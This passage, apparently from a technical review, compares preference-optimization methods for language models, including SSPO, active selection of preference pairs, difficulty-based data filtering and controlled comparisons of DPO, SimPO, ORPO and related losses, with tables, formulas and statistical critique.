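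This objection supports part of the SSPO claim. Lee and colleagues wanted to show that existing SFT data can stand in for preference labels, and their control supports that fairly well because it produces nearly the same gain with an ordinary loss. The control gives much less support for the threshold. A team with 611 labels and a large collection of responses should probably use both, but on the published evidence it could start with DPO plus SFT, which is simpler. Even if the two methods perform equally well, SSPO has one practical advantage, since it doesn't need to run a reference model during training.

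Oliver and colleagues found something similar with images. They trained a classifier on ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and then fine-tuned it on the 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels without unlabelled images. Its error rate was 12.09%, compared with 13.13% for the best semi-supervised method. The extra data were valuable, but a simple way of using them worked at least as well as the specialised ones. A new method that relies on extra data therefore needs to be compared with both a baseline that lacks the data and one that uses them in the most obvious way.

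The objection is most persuasive in specialist fields, where labels need an expert but textbooks and answered questions already exist. Extra data can also do harm there. Oliver and colleagues found that semi-supervised methods could get much worse when the unlabelled images came from different classes than the labelled ones. Lee and colleagues gave SSPO 20,479 unpaired medical responses that plain DPO did not get. With 10% of the labels, SSPO scored 17.7% on a Llama-based medical model, compared with 7.8% for plain DPO. With 1% of the labels on Meerkat-7B, SSPO scored lower than plain DPO. Training with DPO plus SFT on the same medical text could show whether the text or the pseudo-labels caused these differences.

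## Experiments on which preference pairs to label

In the experiments so far, the labelled pairs were usually a random sample from a larger dataset. A team that can afford 2,000 labels could instead choose which 2,000 pairs to send to its annotators. If a model learns more from some pairs than from others, choosing well would have the same effect as buying more labels.

To test a selection rule, experimenters apply it to a pool of candidate pairs with a fixed number of labels. They train one policy on the pairs the rule selects and another on the same number of random pairs, keeping the starting model, loss, annotator and number of updates the same. Random selection is a strong baseline because it requires almost no computation and covers the whole pool. Its results are also noisy, with a 2.6-point spread across SPA's three random draws.

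### Rules for choosing pairs

Uncertainty rules pick the prompts or pairs where a model's predictions are least certain, because labels there should add the most information. Reward-gap rules pick pairs by the difference between the estimated rewards of their responses, but researchers disagree about whether large or small gaps are better. Difficulty rules rank pairs by how badly a model predicts their labels, so they only work on pairs that are already labeled.

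Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested a rule that combines uncertainty with a reward gap. The policy writes $M$ responses to each prompt, and their average negative log-probability estimates the entropy, or spread, of its possible responses:

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log \pi_\theta\big(y^{(m)}\mid x\big)$$

The rule keeps the prompts with the highest entropy. From the responses to those prompts, it picks the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward, $|\beta(h_1-h_2)|$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two responses' log-ratios. A label that contradicts a large predicted gap gives DPO a large correction.

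The formulas suggest two weaknesses. A long response has a lower total probability than a short one, so the entropy estimate favours prompts that lead to long answers. At the start of training, the policy and reference model are identical, so every gap is zero and the rule cannot distinguish between pairs.

### Random choice in online DPO

Oh and colleagues used online DPO, in which the policy keeps generating new responses during training and a judge labels pairs of them. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using prompts from HH-RLHF for harmlessness and helpfulness and prompts from UltraFeedback for general instruction-following. Each run had 625 updates in batches of 64 and used every labelled pair four times, so it required about 10,000 labels. They repeated each run with three seeds.

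The judges were three reward models (the small DeBERTa, the stronger Skywork and the safety-focused Beaver) and three GPT-5 models. The judge that labelled the training pairs also determined the policy's win rate against the SFT model it started from.

The paper's tables cover 27 combinations of task, model and judge. Random choice has the higher average win rate in 17 of them and active selection in 10. With GPT-5 judges, random choice is ahead in all six (± is the standard deviation across seeds):

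| Task | Model | Judge | Random choice | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5 ± 2.9% | 78.5 ± 5.2% |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1 ± 1.2% | 66.4 ± 1.0% |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5 ± 2.2% | 65.1 ± 3.1% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4 ± 1.3% | 49.1 ± 1.5% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1 ± 2.7% | 51.6 ± 1.4% |
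| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7 ± 0.1% | 49.0 ± 0.9% |

Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection has little or no benefit, which if anything overstates its benefit. In the last three rows, the actively trained policy scored about 50% against the SFT model, so it did about as well as that model.

Active selection was also slower. One cycle of choosing pairs, labelling them and updating the policy took 181 seconds, compared with 9 for random choice. If each cycle labels 64 pairs, the extra time is less than 3 seconds per label. That is a lot when a reward model supplies labels almost instantly, but trivial when an expert might need minutes for each one. For a team with human annotators, the win rates are a stronger reason to avoid this rule than the extra time.

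The experiment covers one selection rule at roughly one label count. In Galatolo and Beloucif's learning curve, ordinary DPO had almost levelled off by 5,000 labels, so choosing better pairs to label may add little at 10,000. Selection could matter more with 500 labels, although a rule that learns from the labels it collects would also have fewer to learn from.

#### When training collapses

Active selection seemed to help in one situation, by preserving the general ability of Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task. Oh and colleagues measured general ability as each policy's average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. With Beaver as the judge, accuracy changed by −9.55 ± 15.90 points with random choice and by +0.06 ± 0.36 with active selection. With DeBERTa as the judge, the changes were −12.35 ± 14.08 and −0.39 ± 0.84.

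A standard deviation larger than the average change suggests that a few runs failed badly. Two runs near zero and one that lost about 28 points would produce almost exactly the −9.55 ± 15.90. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection prevents such collapses in fragile models. But on UltraFeedback, Gemma-2B also collapsed under active selection, with a change of −9.40 ± 16.83 points when Skywork was the judge. Across all 27 combinations, the standard deviation exceeds 14 points six times for random choice and three times for active selection. If both were equally prone to collapse, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

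The win rates did not reveal these collapses. With DeBERTa on the harmlessness task, policies often had win rates above 0.9 while their benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points. In one example with Gemma-2B and Beaver, the model's responses averaged 206 characters at the start. After 300 updates, 15 of 16 sampled responses were empty, and from 500 updates onwards all 16 were. The win rate still rose above 0.7, because an empty response is harmless. If a selection experiment reports only the training judge's win rate, the policy with the highest win rate could be one that has stopped answering.

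### Gains from a more varied pool

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report large gains over choosing response pairs at random. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they collected responses from 30 models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. A selection rule picked two of the 30 responses, and Qwen3-235B was the annotator. Each rule selected one pair per prompt, about 60,000 in all, so the rules differed only in which responses they paired.

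Several of the rules use a reward model that gives each response an estimated reward with an upper bound $\overline{r}$ and a lower bound $\underline{r}$. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap, by maximising

$$\sigma\big(\overline{r}(x,y_1)-\underline{r}(x,y_2)\big)$$

DRTS also selects for large gaps, but it draws a random reward for each response from between the bounds, then pairs a high-reward response with a low-reward one. InfoMax picks the pair whose preference is most uncertain, and DTS pairs two responses that look good. DeltaQwen uses no labels. It always treats the response from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as chosen and the one from the 0.6-billion-parameter model as rejected.

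The table gives the judge's average score out of 5 for the chosen and rejected responses, and the average improvement on four benchmarks, in points, after training an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Rule | Chosen | Rejected | Gain with DPO | Gain with SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 4.6 | 16.6 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| DTS | 4.86 | 4.58 | 2.3 | 10.3 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 12.0 | 17.5 |
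| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 12.7 | 18.1 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | 13.7 | 14.5 |

These results conflict only partly with those of Oh and colleagues, because selecting pairs by uncertainty alone does worse than random choice here too. The gains come from choosing pairs with large reward gaps. Policies trained with DPO on only 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB beat policies trained on 60,000 random pairs.

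These gains are probably a little too high, because Melikidze and colleagues picked each active rule's settings from 12 combinations, partly by the score after DPO training, while random choice had no such settings to tune. When they repeated the two gap rules with five seeds, DRTS gained 11.4 ± 0.6 points and DeltaUCB 10.1 ± 0.6. DRTS still leads random choice by 6.8 points, far more than variation between seeds would explain.

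With SimPO, DRTS loses most of its advantage over random choice. It leads by 1.5 points, about one standard deviation across SimPO seeds. Training on random pairs with SimPO also works better than training on DRTS pairs with DPO, so changing the loss helped more than choosing the pairs.

DeltaQwen beats both active rules with DPO, which suggests that a known difference in model quality can replace the labels, at least on common kinds of prompt. However, it worked poorly for training a separate reward model, where it produced a gain of 10.0 points on a reward-model benchmark, compared with 27.8 for random pairs.

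The pool of candidates probably explains much of the disagreement with Oh and colleagues. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted DRTS to responses from the 15 largest models, its gain fell from 11.2 points to 1.7, but with the five largest and five smallest models it was 9.0. A gap rule needs bad responses as well as good ones, and the 15 largest models seldom produce bad ones. In online DPO, all the candidates come from a single policy, so large gaps are presumably even rarer. The rules also differ, as Oh and colleagues measured gaps with the policy's own log-ratios, while Melikidze and colleagues used an existing reward model. Running both rules on both pools would separate these explanations. The label budget is a less likely cause, because the gap rules were already ahead with 10,000 pairs.

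### Hard pairs or easy pairs

Two studies that choose among labelled pairs reach opposite conclusions. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep the hardest 10%. They use a model that has already been through preference training to compute the gap between the chosen and rejected responses,

$$\Delta = \beta\,(h_w-h_l)$$

and keep the pairs with the smallest values. Their argument is that the DPO gradient contains the factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$, so a pair with a small gap produces a larger update.

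The ranking uses the sign of Δ, so it starts with the most negative gaps, where the selecting model favours the rejected response. Qi and colleagues also argue that uncertainty is greatest when the gap is zero, but this supports keeping pairs near zero rather than far below it. Some of the most negative pairs will have wrong labels.

Compared with a random 10%, the subset chosen by the rule raised the length-controlled win rate by 1.3 points on SHP, 1.0 on Skywork, 0.9 on UltraFeedback and 1.3 on RLHFlow. The subsets ranged from about 6,000 to 38,500 pairs. The results have no error bars or repeated seeds, and one point is only about eight prompts. However, the rule beat random selection on all four datasets, which would happen by chance one time in 16 if the two methods were equally good.

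In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) instead discard the hardest half of the pairs. They split the labelled data in two, train a DPO model on each half, and use each model to compute the DPO loss on the half it wasn't trained on. After three such splits, they average the losses for each pair and drop the half with the highest averages. A high loss means a small or negative gap. They found that different models learn pairs in a similar order, so the half they discard would probably include most of the pairs that Qi and colleagues keep.

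On UltraFeedback, this method, Selective DPO, raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B. These gains are over DPO on the whole dataset, not on a random half. The baseline scores come from the SimPO paper and may not be fully comparable.

Their own training curves are better evidence, covering four models and two datasets with three seeds and the same training recipe. Training on the easier pairs beat training on all pairs throughout, even when the easy pairs came in random order. Training on a random subset of the same size would still have been a useful comparison, since it would show whether stopping earlier has some of the same effect.

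Reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs did not prevent the harm, so wrong labels are unlikely to be the main problem. Gao and colleagues think these pairs are beyond the model's ability. On a dataset of about 7,000 pairs, the best share to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model. Model size can't explain why the two studies disagree, however, because the models they trained with DPO on UltraFeedback were of similar size. The evidence for dropping hard pairs is stronger, with larger margins and repeated runs, but neither group trained on the other's choice of pairs.

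Response quality may also matter alongside the gap. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, score responses by their similarity to an answer from GPT-4o. They set aside the third of the prompts whose responses vary most in quality, and of the rest keep the half with the higher average. On AlpacaEval, the selected third of UltraFeedback compares with a random third as follows:

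| Model and loss | Random third | Selected third |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 6.8% | 6.7% |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 13.5% | 17.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, SimPO | 4.9% | 25.2% |

The 20-point margin in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because training with SimPO on the random third barely changed Llama-3-8B's score from the 4.0% it had before preference training. The paper reports no results from repeated seeds.

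Large gaps worked very well in ActiveUltraFeedback, but with Llama-3-8B and DPO, the prompts with the most variable responses gave only 8.6%, less than a random third of the prompts did. The quality of the chosen responses might explain this. DRTS found pairs with a large gap and an excellent chosen response, but a prompt can have variable responses without having an excellent one. Good responses are not enough either, since DTS paired excellent responses of almost equal quality and did worse than random choice.

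### Labels used in choosing

A selection rule can save labels only if it can be applied before the pairs are labeled. The rules of Qi and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both depend on which response was chosen, so a team that labels 60,000 pairs and keeps 6,000 still pays for 60,000 labels. Such a rule may improve the data or shorten training, but to justify its use of a label budget, it has to beat DPO on the full dataset. Qi and colleagues' subset only matched the full dataset on UltraFeedback, with 18.41% against 18.44%, but was ahead by 2.4 points on Skywork.

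The savings in computation are also smaller than the share of data discarded. Qi and colleagues must run two models on both responses in every pair before ranking the pairs. On Skywork, selection and training together took 83 minutes, compared with 126 for training on all the pairs, so discarding 90% of them saved 34% of the time. Selective DPO trains six extra models on half the data each, which is equivalent to three additional passes over the full dataset.

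Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Better Alignment*, do the most scoring before discarding data. Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote 54,236 responses, and three copies of Qwen3-8B rated each one for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness. A fourth copy looked for flaws and slightly lowered the ratings. The method, DMAPO, keeps a response as desirable if all three ratings are at least 7 out of 10, or as undesirable if all are at most 4, provided the ratings don't vary too much. It kept only 1,871 responses. Selecting them took about 217,000 model judgments, or 116 per response kept, and training took only 0.6 of the 13.8 GPU-hours.

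Yao and colleagues trained with KTO, using four seeds, and included a random sample of the same size:

| Training data | Responses | MT-Bench | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.41 | 93.2% |
| Random | 1,871 | 7.10 ± 0.11 | 91.6 ± 0.7% |
| DMAPO | 1,871 | 7.50 ± 0.05 | 95.5 ± 0.4% |

The margins over random choice are much larger than the variation between seeds. But on MT-Bench, most of the 0.40-point lead exists because training on random responses made the model worse, and the lead over the untrained model is 0.09 points. Random choice is also at a disadvantage with KTO, because most responses in the pool are not clearly desirable or undesirable.

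When Yao and colleagues formed 742 pairs from the selected responses and trained with DPO, the model scored 7.35 on MT-Bench, below its score before training. With Llama-3.1-8B, even KTO lowered the score slightly, from 7.85 to 7.80. Training on all 54,236 Mistral responses gave only 7.05, so filtering seems to improve the training data. However, the method reduces the number of examples used in training, not the number that need judging.

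ActiveUltraFeedback's rules could save labels in practice because they need a judge only for the two selected responses. In the experiment, Melikidze and colleagues had the judge score all 30 responses to every prompt in advance so that they could compare many rules without repeating the judging. However, the rules' reward estimates start from a model that others had already trained on preference data, and a team working in an unusual field or language may not have one.

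Selection makes most sense when scoring costs much less than labelling. Lee and colleagues estimate that a human label costs about $0.67 and a GPT-4o reference answer $0.005. A team that keeps a third of its prompts would pay for three reference answers per label, adding about 2% to the cost, which even a small reduction in the number of labels would cover. The evidence that selection reduces the number of human labels needed is still weak. On Preference-Dissection, the human-labelled dataset in their study, the selected third beat a random third by 0.5 points with DPO and 0.7 with SimPO.

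## Independent comparisons of many methods under one protocol

A matched control compares a new method with one baseline, but a team choosing a loss wants to know how a dozen of them rank. Scores from separate papers can't be pooled to produce that ranking, because different groups get different scores for the same model. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct before further training, the SimPO paper reports a length-controlled win rate of 26.0%, while *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) reports 22.9%, a gap larger than many reported margins between methods.

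Differences in training can change a baseline's score even more. Zhao and colleagues trained that model with DPO and scored it at 38.0% after one pass over the data, 41.9% after three passes, and 43.7% after three passes and further tuning. The extra training and tuning raised SimPO's score only from 48.0% to 48.4%. Its lead over DPO therefore shrank from 10.0 points to 4.8, and a later paper could cite either figure.

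Under a common protocol, experimenters use the same starting model, SFT stage and preference data for every method, search a comparable range of settings for each, and score all the policies in the same way. It also helps if none of the methods is their own, since people tend to tune their own method most carefully.

### Eight losses from the same starting point

Gorbatovski and colleagues made one of the most thorough comparisons of this kind, which they presented at the ICML conference in 2026. It covers eight losses. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO compare the two responses to a prompt. APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT score each response on its own, pushing the chosen response's score up and the rejected response's score down. (Cal-DPO also contains a comparison, but Gorbatovski and colleagues place it in this group.)

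ORPO and ASFT show the contrast most clearly, because both use the log-odds $o = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ of a response's length-normalised probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(o_w-o_l)\big) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} = -\log\sigma(\beta o_w)-\log\sigma(-\beta o_l)$$

The published versions of ORPO and ASFT are one-stage losses without β. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved SFT into a separate stage and added β so that all eight losses could share one procedure. In a preliminary test on Llama 3.1 8B, the original ORPO scored 14.8%, while its preference term alone, applied after a separate SFT stage, scored 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%. In the main experiments, tuning β added 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. Testing ORPO as published can therefore give very different results from testing its preference term after separate SFT.

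For the main instruction-following experiments, the study trained each starting model on all 207,865 UltraChat examples and then made one pass over 61,135 UltraFeedback pairs. It tried at least six values of β for each loss, usually with four learning rates. The range of β depended on the loss, for example 0.001 to 0.1 for DPO and 0.05 to 5 for SimPO on the Llama models. The study also trained 3-billion-parameter models to summarise Reddit posts and Qwen 2.5 models to solve maths problems. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total, which helps explain why such studies are rare.

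The table gives the best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for the Llama models and the average accuracy on six maths benchmarks for the Qwen models.

| Loss | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 8B, mean of best three runs | Qwen 7B, maths | Qwen 14B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.0% | 10.3% | – | 22.2% | 24.0% |
| DPO | 11.4% | 26.8% | 26.2% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| IPO | 11.2% | 28.2% | 27.1% | 30.0% | 32.3% |
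| SimPO | 10.6% | 27.7% | 27.0% | 28.9% | 31.5% |
| ORPO with β | 10.7% | 28.3% | 25.7% | 29.7% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | 10.4% | 23.2% | 22.5% | 28.4% | 30.8% |
| NCA | 10.3% | 23.2% | 22.5% | 28.6% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | 10.6% | 23.2% | 22.8% | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| ASFT with β | 10.6% | 20.8% | 20.3% | 29.0% | 30.8% |

#### Advantages over DPO that disappear

Once DPO's settings are properly tuned, most of the other losses' claimed advantages disappear. On Llama 8B, four of them scored 3.6 to 6.0 points below DPO. The other three scored 0.8 to 1.4 points above it, but each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Gorbatovski and colleagues chose which of several runs to report by their scores on the benchmark itself, which inflates every reported score by an unknown amount. ORPO had the best single run but fell behind DPO when the best three runs were averaged. On the maths problems, which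 need no judge, DPO had the highest average at both model sizes, although ORPO nearly tied with it at 14B.

An earlier and smaller comparison in *PORT* (2024) had consistent results. Models trained with DPO solved 58.9% of a set of grade-school maths problems, while those trained with IPO, KTO and ORPO solved between 54.6% and 56.4%, even after extensive tuning of each method.

In Gorbatovski and colleagues' search, the common value β = 0.1 was best for DPO in only one of six settings, the maths experiment with Qwen 7B. In the three instruction-following settings, the best value was between 0.003 and 0.01. The best β for 611 pairs may be different, but a DPO baseline with β fixed at 0.1, like the one in the SSPO paper, could well be too weak.

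#### Comparing responses or scoring them separately

It still matters whether a loss compares two responses or scores them separately. On Llama 8B, every loss of the first kind beat every loss of the second. The same was true for Mistral 7B on both AlpacaEval 2 win rates and on ArenaHard, another judged benchmark, and for Qwen 14B on maths. On Llama 8B, ORPO beat ASFT by 7.4 points, although both losses use the same log-odds.

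Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated this matched comparison on the maths problems with two other ways of scoring a response, from the methods AlphaPO and f-DPO. The version that compares responses scored higher all four times, by 0.2 and 0.3 points at 7B, which could be chance, and by 2.4 and 0.9 points at 14B.

On Llama 3B, the two groups' average win rates differed by only half a point. On the Reddit summaries, models trained with seven of the eight losses won between 90% and 93% of comparisons with the reference summaries, so the task may have been too easy to reveal differences between the losses.

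Unequal tuning probably doesn't explain the result on Llama 8B. The listed grids gave DPO and IPO 18 combinations of β and learning rate each, SimPO 7 and ORPO 24, while the losses that score responses separately had 24 to 36. The range of learning rates is a more serious concern. APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO all did best at the lowest rate tried, so a lower one might have helped them. On Mistral, however, all four losses that compare responses also did best at the lowest rate, and they still outperformed the others.

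#### What the permutation test can show

To check whether the split between the two groups could be chance, Gorbatovski and colleagues used a permutation test. They took the average score of the four comparing losses and subtracted the average of the other four. Then they imagined assigning the eight scores to two groups of four in every possible way, of which there are

$$\binom{8}{4} = 70$$

The p-value is the share of these assignments that give a difference at least as large as the real one. The real assignment always counts, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014.

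| Score | Difference, Llama 3B | p | Difference, Llama 8B | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate | 0.49 points | 0.057 | 5.13 points | 0.014 |
| Raw win rate | 1.51 points | 0.014 | 7.36 points | 0.014 |
| ArenaHard | 1.40 points | 0.014 | 4.85 points | 0.014 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 0.01 | 0.443 | 0.25 | 0.014 |

The difference is largest when the four highest scores are all in the first group. A p-value of 0.014, the smallest possible with only eight losses, therefore means exactly that every comparing loss outscored every loss in the other group, by any margin. This is why a lead of 1.5 points in raw win rate at 3B gets the same p-value as a lead of 7.4 points at 8B.

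The test treats each loss as one observation and ignores how much its score would vary between training runs. The four results at 8B are also not independent, because they all come from the same eight policies. Mistral and Qwen 14B are better confirmation because they required new training runs. Their scores showed the same complete separation, so the test would also give 0.014 there.

#### A possible reason for the difference

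Adding the same amount to the scores of both responses leaves a comparing loss unchanged, because only their difference counts. A loss that scores responses separately does react. Suppose that in ASFT, with β = 1, both responses to a prompt have high log-odds, 3 for the chosen response and 2 for the rejected one. The ranking is already right. Shifting both scores by a small amount $c$ changes the loss at the rate

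$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dc} = \sigma(3)-1+\sigma(2) \approx 0.83$$

so training can reduce the loss by lowering both scores. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that this uses up capacity the model needs for pairs it still ranks wrongly. A large model on an easy task has capacity to spare, and a small model on a hard task can't do either job well, which would leave the clearest differences in between.

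They tested the idea with tiny networks trained on artificial scores, averaging over 1,000 seeds. When the average score was the same for every prompt, all the losses were equally accurate. When it varied between prompts, the comparing losses did better in networks of intermediate size, but the gap vanished in larger ones. This supports the mechanism, but it is hard to tell in advance whether a real model is of intermediate size for its dataset.

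The eight losses did not include KTO, which leaves a gap for work on scarce labels, where KTO is a common baseline. Some methods in this area, such as SSPO, score unpaired responses one at a time. A loss that compares the two responses in a pair can't be used on unpaired responses, so the result doesn't show that these methods should avoid scoring them separately.

#### Fewer SFT examples, not fewer labels

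In one experiment, Gorbatovski and colleagues varied the amount of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data but used the same preference data throughout, about 61,000 labelled pairs, so the results don't show how the losses perform when preference data are scarce. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of UltraChat, and then applied each loss. All the losses reached at least 95% of their full-data score with 5% to 10% of the SFT examples.

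The experiment therefore doesn't show that 5% to 10% of the preference labels would be enough. Even its result for SFT data may depend on having many preference labels, because training on them can make up for some of what a short SFT stage leaves out. With 611 pairs, preference training might not do enough to improve a weak starting model.

Results from Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the ranking of methods depends on the starting model. When they trained the starting model on only 1% to 5% of the SFT data, DPO and IPO did better than the others, perhaps because a reference model stabilises training. At 3%, ASFT even overtook ORPO and SimPO. The researchers reused the settings that worked best after full SFT, so some methods may have done worse because those settings no longer suited them. A team short of both demonstrations and preference labels still has some reason to start with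 DPO or IPO.

### Best scores and expected scores

Comparing each method's best run is useful to teams that can run the same hyperparameter search, but most can't. In "A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO", Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) criticise papers that tune a new method but compare it with a baseline at fixed default settings. They examined how DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO (a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the response's length) perform away from their best settings.

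The study trained Phi-3 Medium, a model with 14 billion parameters, on one safety dataset and tested it on prompts from another. A reward model scored the responses. At their best settings, the three methods performed similarly. SimPO beat DPO on 51.1% of prompts and lost on 47.5%. This small lead may be partly due to the search, which covered 24 combinations of SimPO's own settings but only five values of β for DPO.

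Further down the ranking of runs, DPO's results worsened faster than SimPO's. When Ahrabian and colleagues compared the run at each method's 75th percentile, DPO's share of wins against SimPO dropped to 44.3%. Many DPO runs barely improved on the SFT model. They recommend starting with SimPO because it is less sensitive to its settings, even though they proposed LN-DPO themselves.

How sensitive a method looks also depends on which settings the experimenters try. Ahrabian and colleagues tried values of β from 0.01 to 0.5 for DPO and found that lower values gave higher but more variable scores. The larger values probably account for some of the weak runs. Gorbatovski and colleagues, who tried no values above 0.1 on the Llama models, found that losses with a reference model were generally more stable than those without one. The studies also differ in models, data and scoring, so it isn't clear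 that DPO is fragile in general.

#### Calculating an expected score

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a way to take tuning effort into account. Instead of the best score found, they estimate the best score that someone should expect after trying $n$ random settings. Let $\hat P(V\le v)$ be the share of an experimenter's runs that score at most $v$. The chance that all $n$ tries score at most $v$ is that share raised to the power $n$, which gives

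$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[\text{best of } n] = \sum_v v\,\Big(\hat P(V\le v)^n-\hat P(V<v)^n\Big)$$

Suppose method A scores 20% at four of five settings and 30% at the fifth, while method B scores 25% at all five. Comparing best scores puts A ahead by 5 points. But A's expected best score is 22% with one try, 24.9% with three and 25.9% with four, so B is the better choice for anyone limited to three tries or fewer.

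Dodge and colleagues found cases where the number of trials determined which model scored higher. In one, they ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression and a neural network on a sentiment task. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than about 10 trials, and the neural network did better with more. Calculating the expected scores requires no extra training, only the scores of runs that experimenters usually discard.

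Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the estimate tends to be too low, and they derived an unbiased version. But Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) compared three estimators in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better, which they link to the importance of low variance. For comparing methods, the choice of estimator probably matters less than publishing the scores of all the runs.

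Another reason the formula is too optimistic with few labels is that it assumes the team can recognise its best run. If 61 validation pairs can't separate two reasonable settings, trying more settings gains less than the formula predicts. If validation carries no information, the expected score stays at the average over settings, however many the team tries. That average would favour B in the example above.

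### More algorithms on a smaller model

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared more methods than Gorbatovski and colleagues but used a smaller model. They ran more than 3,500 training runs covering 17 algorithms, by their abstract's count, including PPO and other reinforcement learning methods. Each run started from a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma. They tuned three settings per algorithm, with three values for each. Spangher had helped develop one of the algorithms, DRO, which finished in the middle of the ranking.

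The table shows how often selected policies beat the SFT model on 200 prompts, according to a judge with 7 billion parameters.

| Algorithm | Reddit summaries | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

REINFORCE and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods that are simpler than PPO. With 200 prompts, a win rate near 69% has a standard error of about 3 points, so DPO could have trailed GRPO by 6 points on summaries by chance. IPO trailed DPO by 18 points on the second task, which is much too large a gap to be chance. IPO and DPO tied on summaries, which is a good reason not to rank losses on a single task. Spangher and colleagues estimate that the judge was only about 70% accurate, which adds to the uncertainty.

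Algorithms with the same name may also differ between papers. Spangher and colleagues used online DPO, as Oh and colleagues did, so labels were never scarce. The best β for their online DPO was 0 on both versions of the summarisation task. With β = 0, the standard DPO loss is log 2 whatever the policy does, so the model learns nothing. Their β must therefore have a different role, which makes their scores weak evidence about ordinary DPO.

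They also used only one model size. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), which compares 20 DPO variants with repeated seeds, criticises testing a single size because it found that method rankings can reverse between 3 and 7 billion parameters.

### Gains from combining changes

Some parts of DPO variants might be useful even if most of the variants do no better than a tuned DPO. Zhao and colleagues split more than ten losses into seven components and tested them on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Some variants overlap. For example, ORPO's preference term behaves approximately like DPO with length normalisation and no reference model, although length normalisation is better known from SimPO.

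They also showed that SimPO and LN-DPO are two ends of one family. Write $a$ for a response's average log-probability per token under the policy and $a^{\text{ref}}$ for the same quantity under the reference model. The loss is then

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta(a_w-a_l)-\alpha\beta\,(a^{\text{ref}}_w-a^{\text{ref}}_l)-(1-\alpha)\gamma\Big)$$

At α = 0 this is SimPO, and at α = 1 it is LN-DPO. Values in between, which Zhao and colleagues call a mixed reference policy, worked better than either end. Their method, RainbowPO, combines this with length normalisation and contextual scaling, which weights prompts by how uncertain the reference model is. They added the changes one at a time and tuned each new one while keeping the earlier choices:

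| Change added | Length-controlled win rate, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Length-controlled win rate, Llama-3-70B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (DPO, three passes) | 41.9% | 57.8% |
| Length normalisation | 44.3% | 61.4% |
| Mixed reference policy | 47.5% | 61.9% |
| Different learning-rate warm-up | 48.5% | 63.4% |
| Contextual scaling | 51.7% | 63.9% |

Testing each change on its own would have missed much of this. Contextual scaling lowered the GPT-4 judge's score by 0.7 points when added to DPO alone, but raised it by 3.1 when added as the last step. Other components did not combine well. Length-normalised DPO scored 4.4 points lower with an added SFT term on the chosen responses. This doesn't contradict the gains from DPO plus SFT in the SSPO paper, because the SFT term there used new text from another dataset.

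A search of this kind can also raise the final score by chance, because it compares many settings. After length normalisation, the remaining steps added 7.4 points with GPT-4 as the judge but only 2.6 with Llama. If Zhao and colleagues chose settings by the GPT-4 score, as seems likely, part of the 7.4-point gain may be specific to that judge. Removing the mixed reference policy from the finished method lowered the GPT-4 score by 1.1 points and raised the Llama score by 0.7, so the policy's contribution is doubtful.

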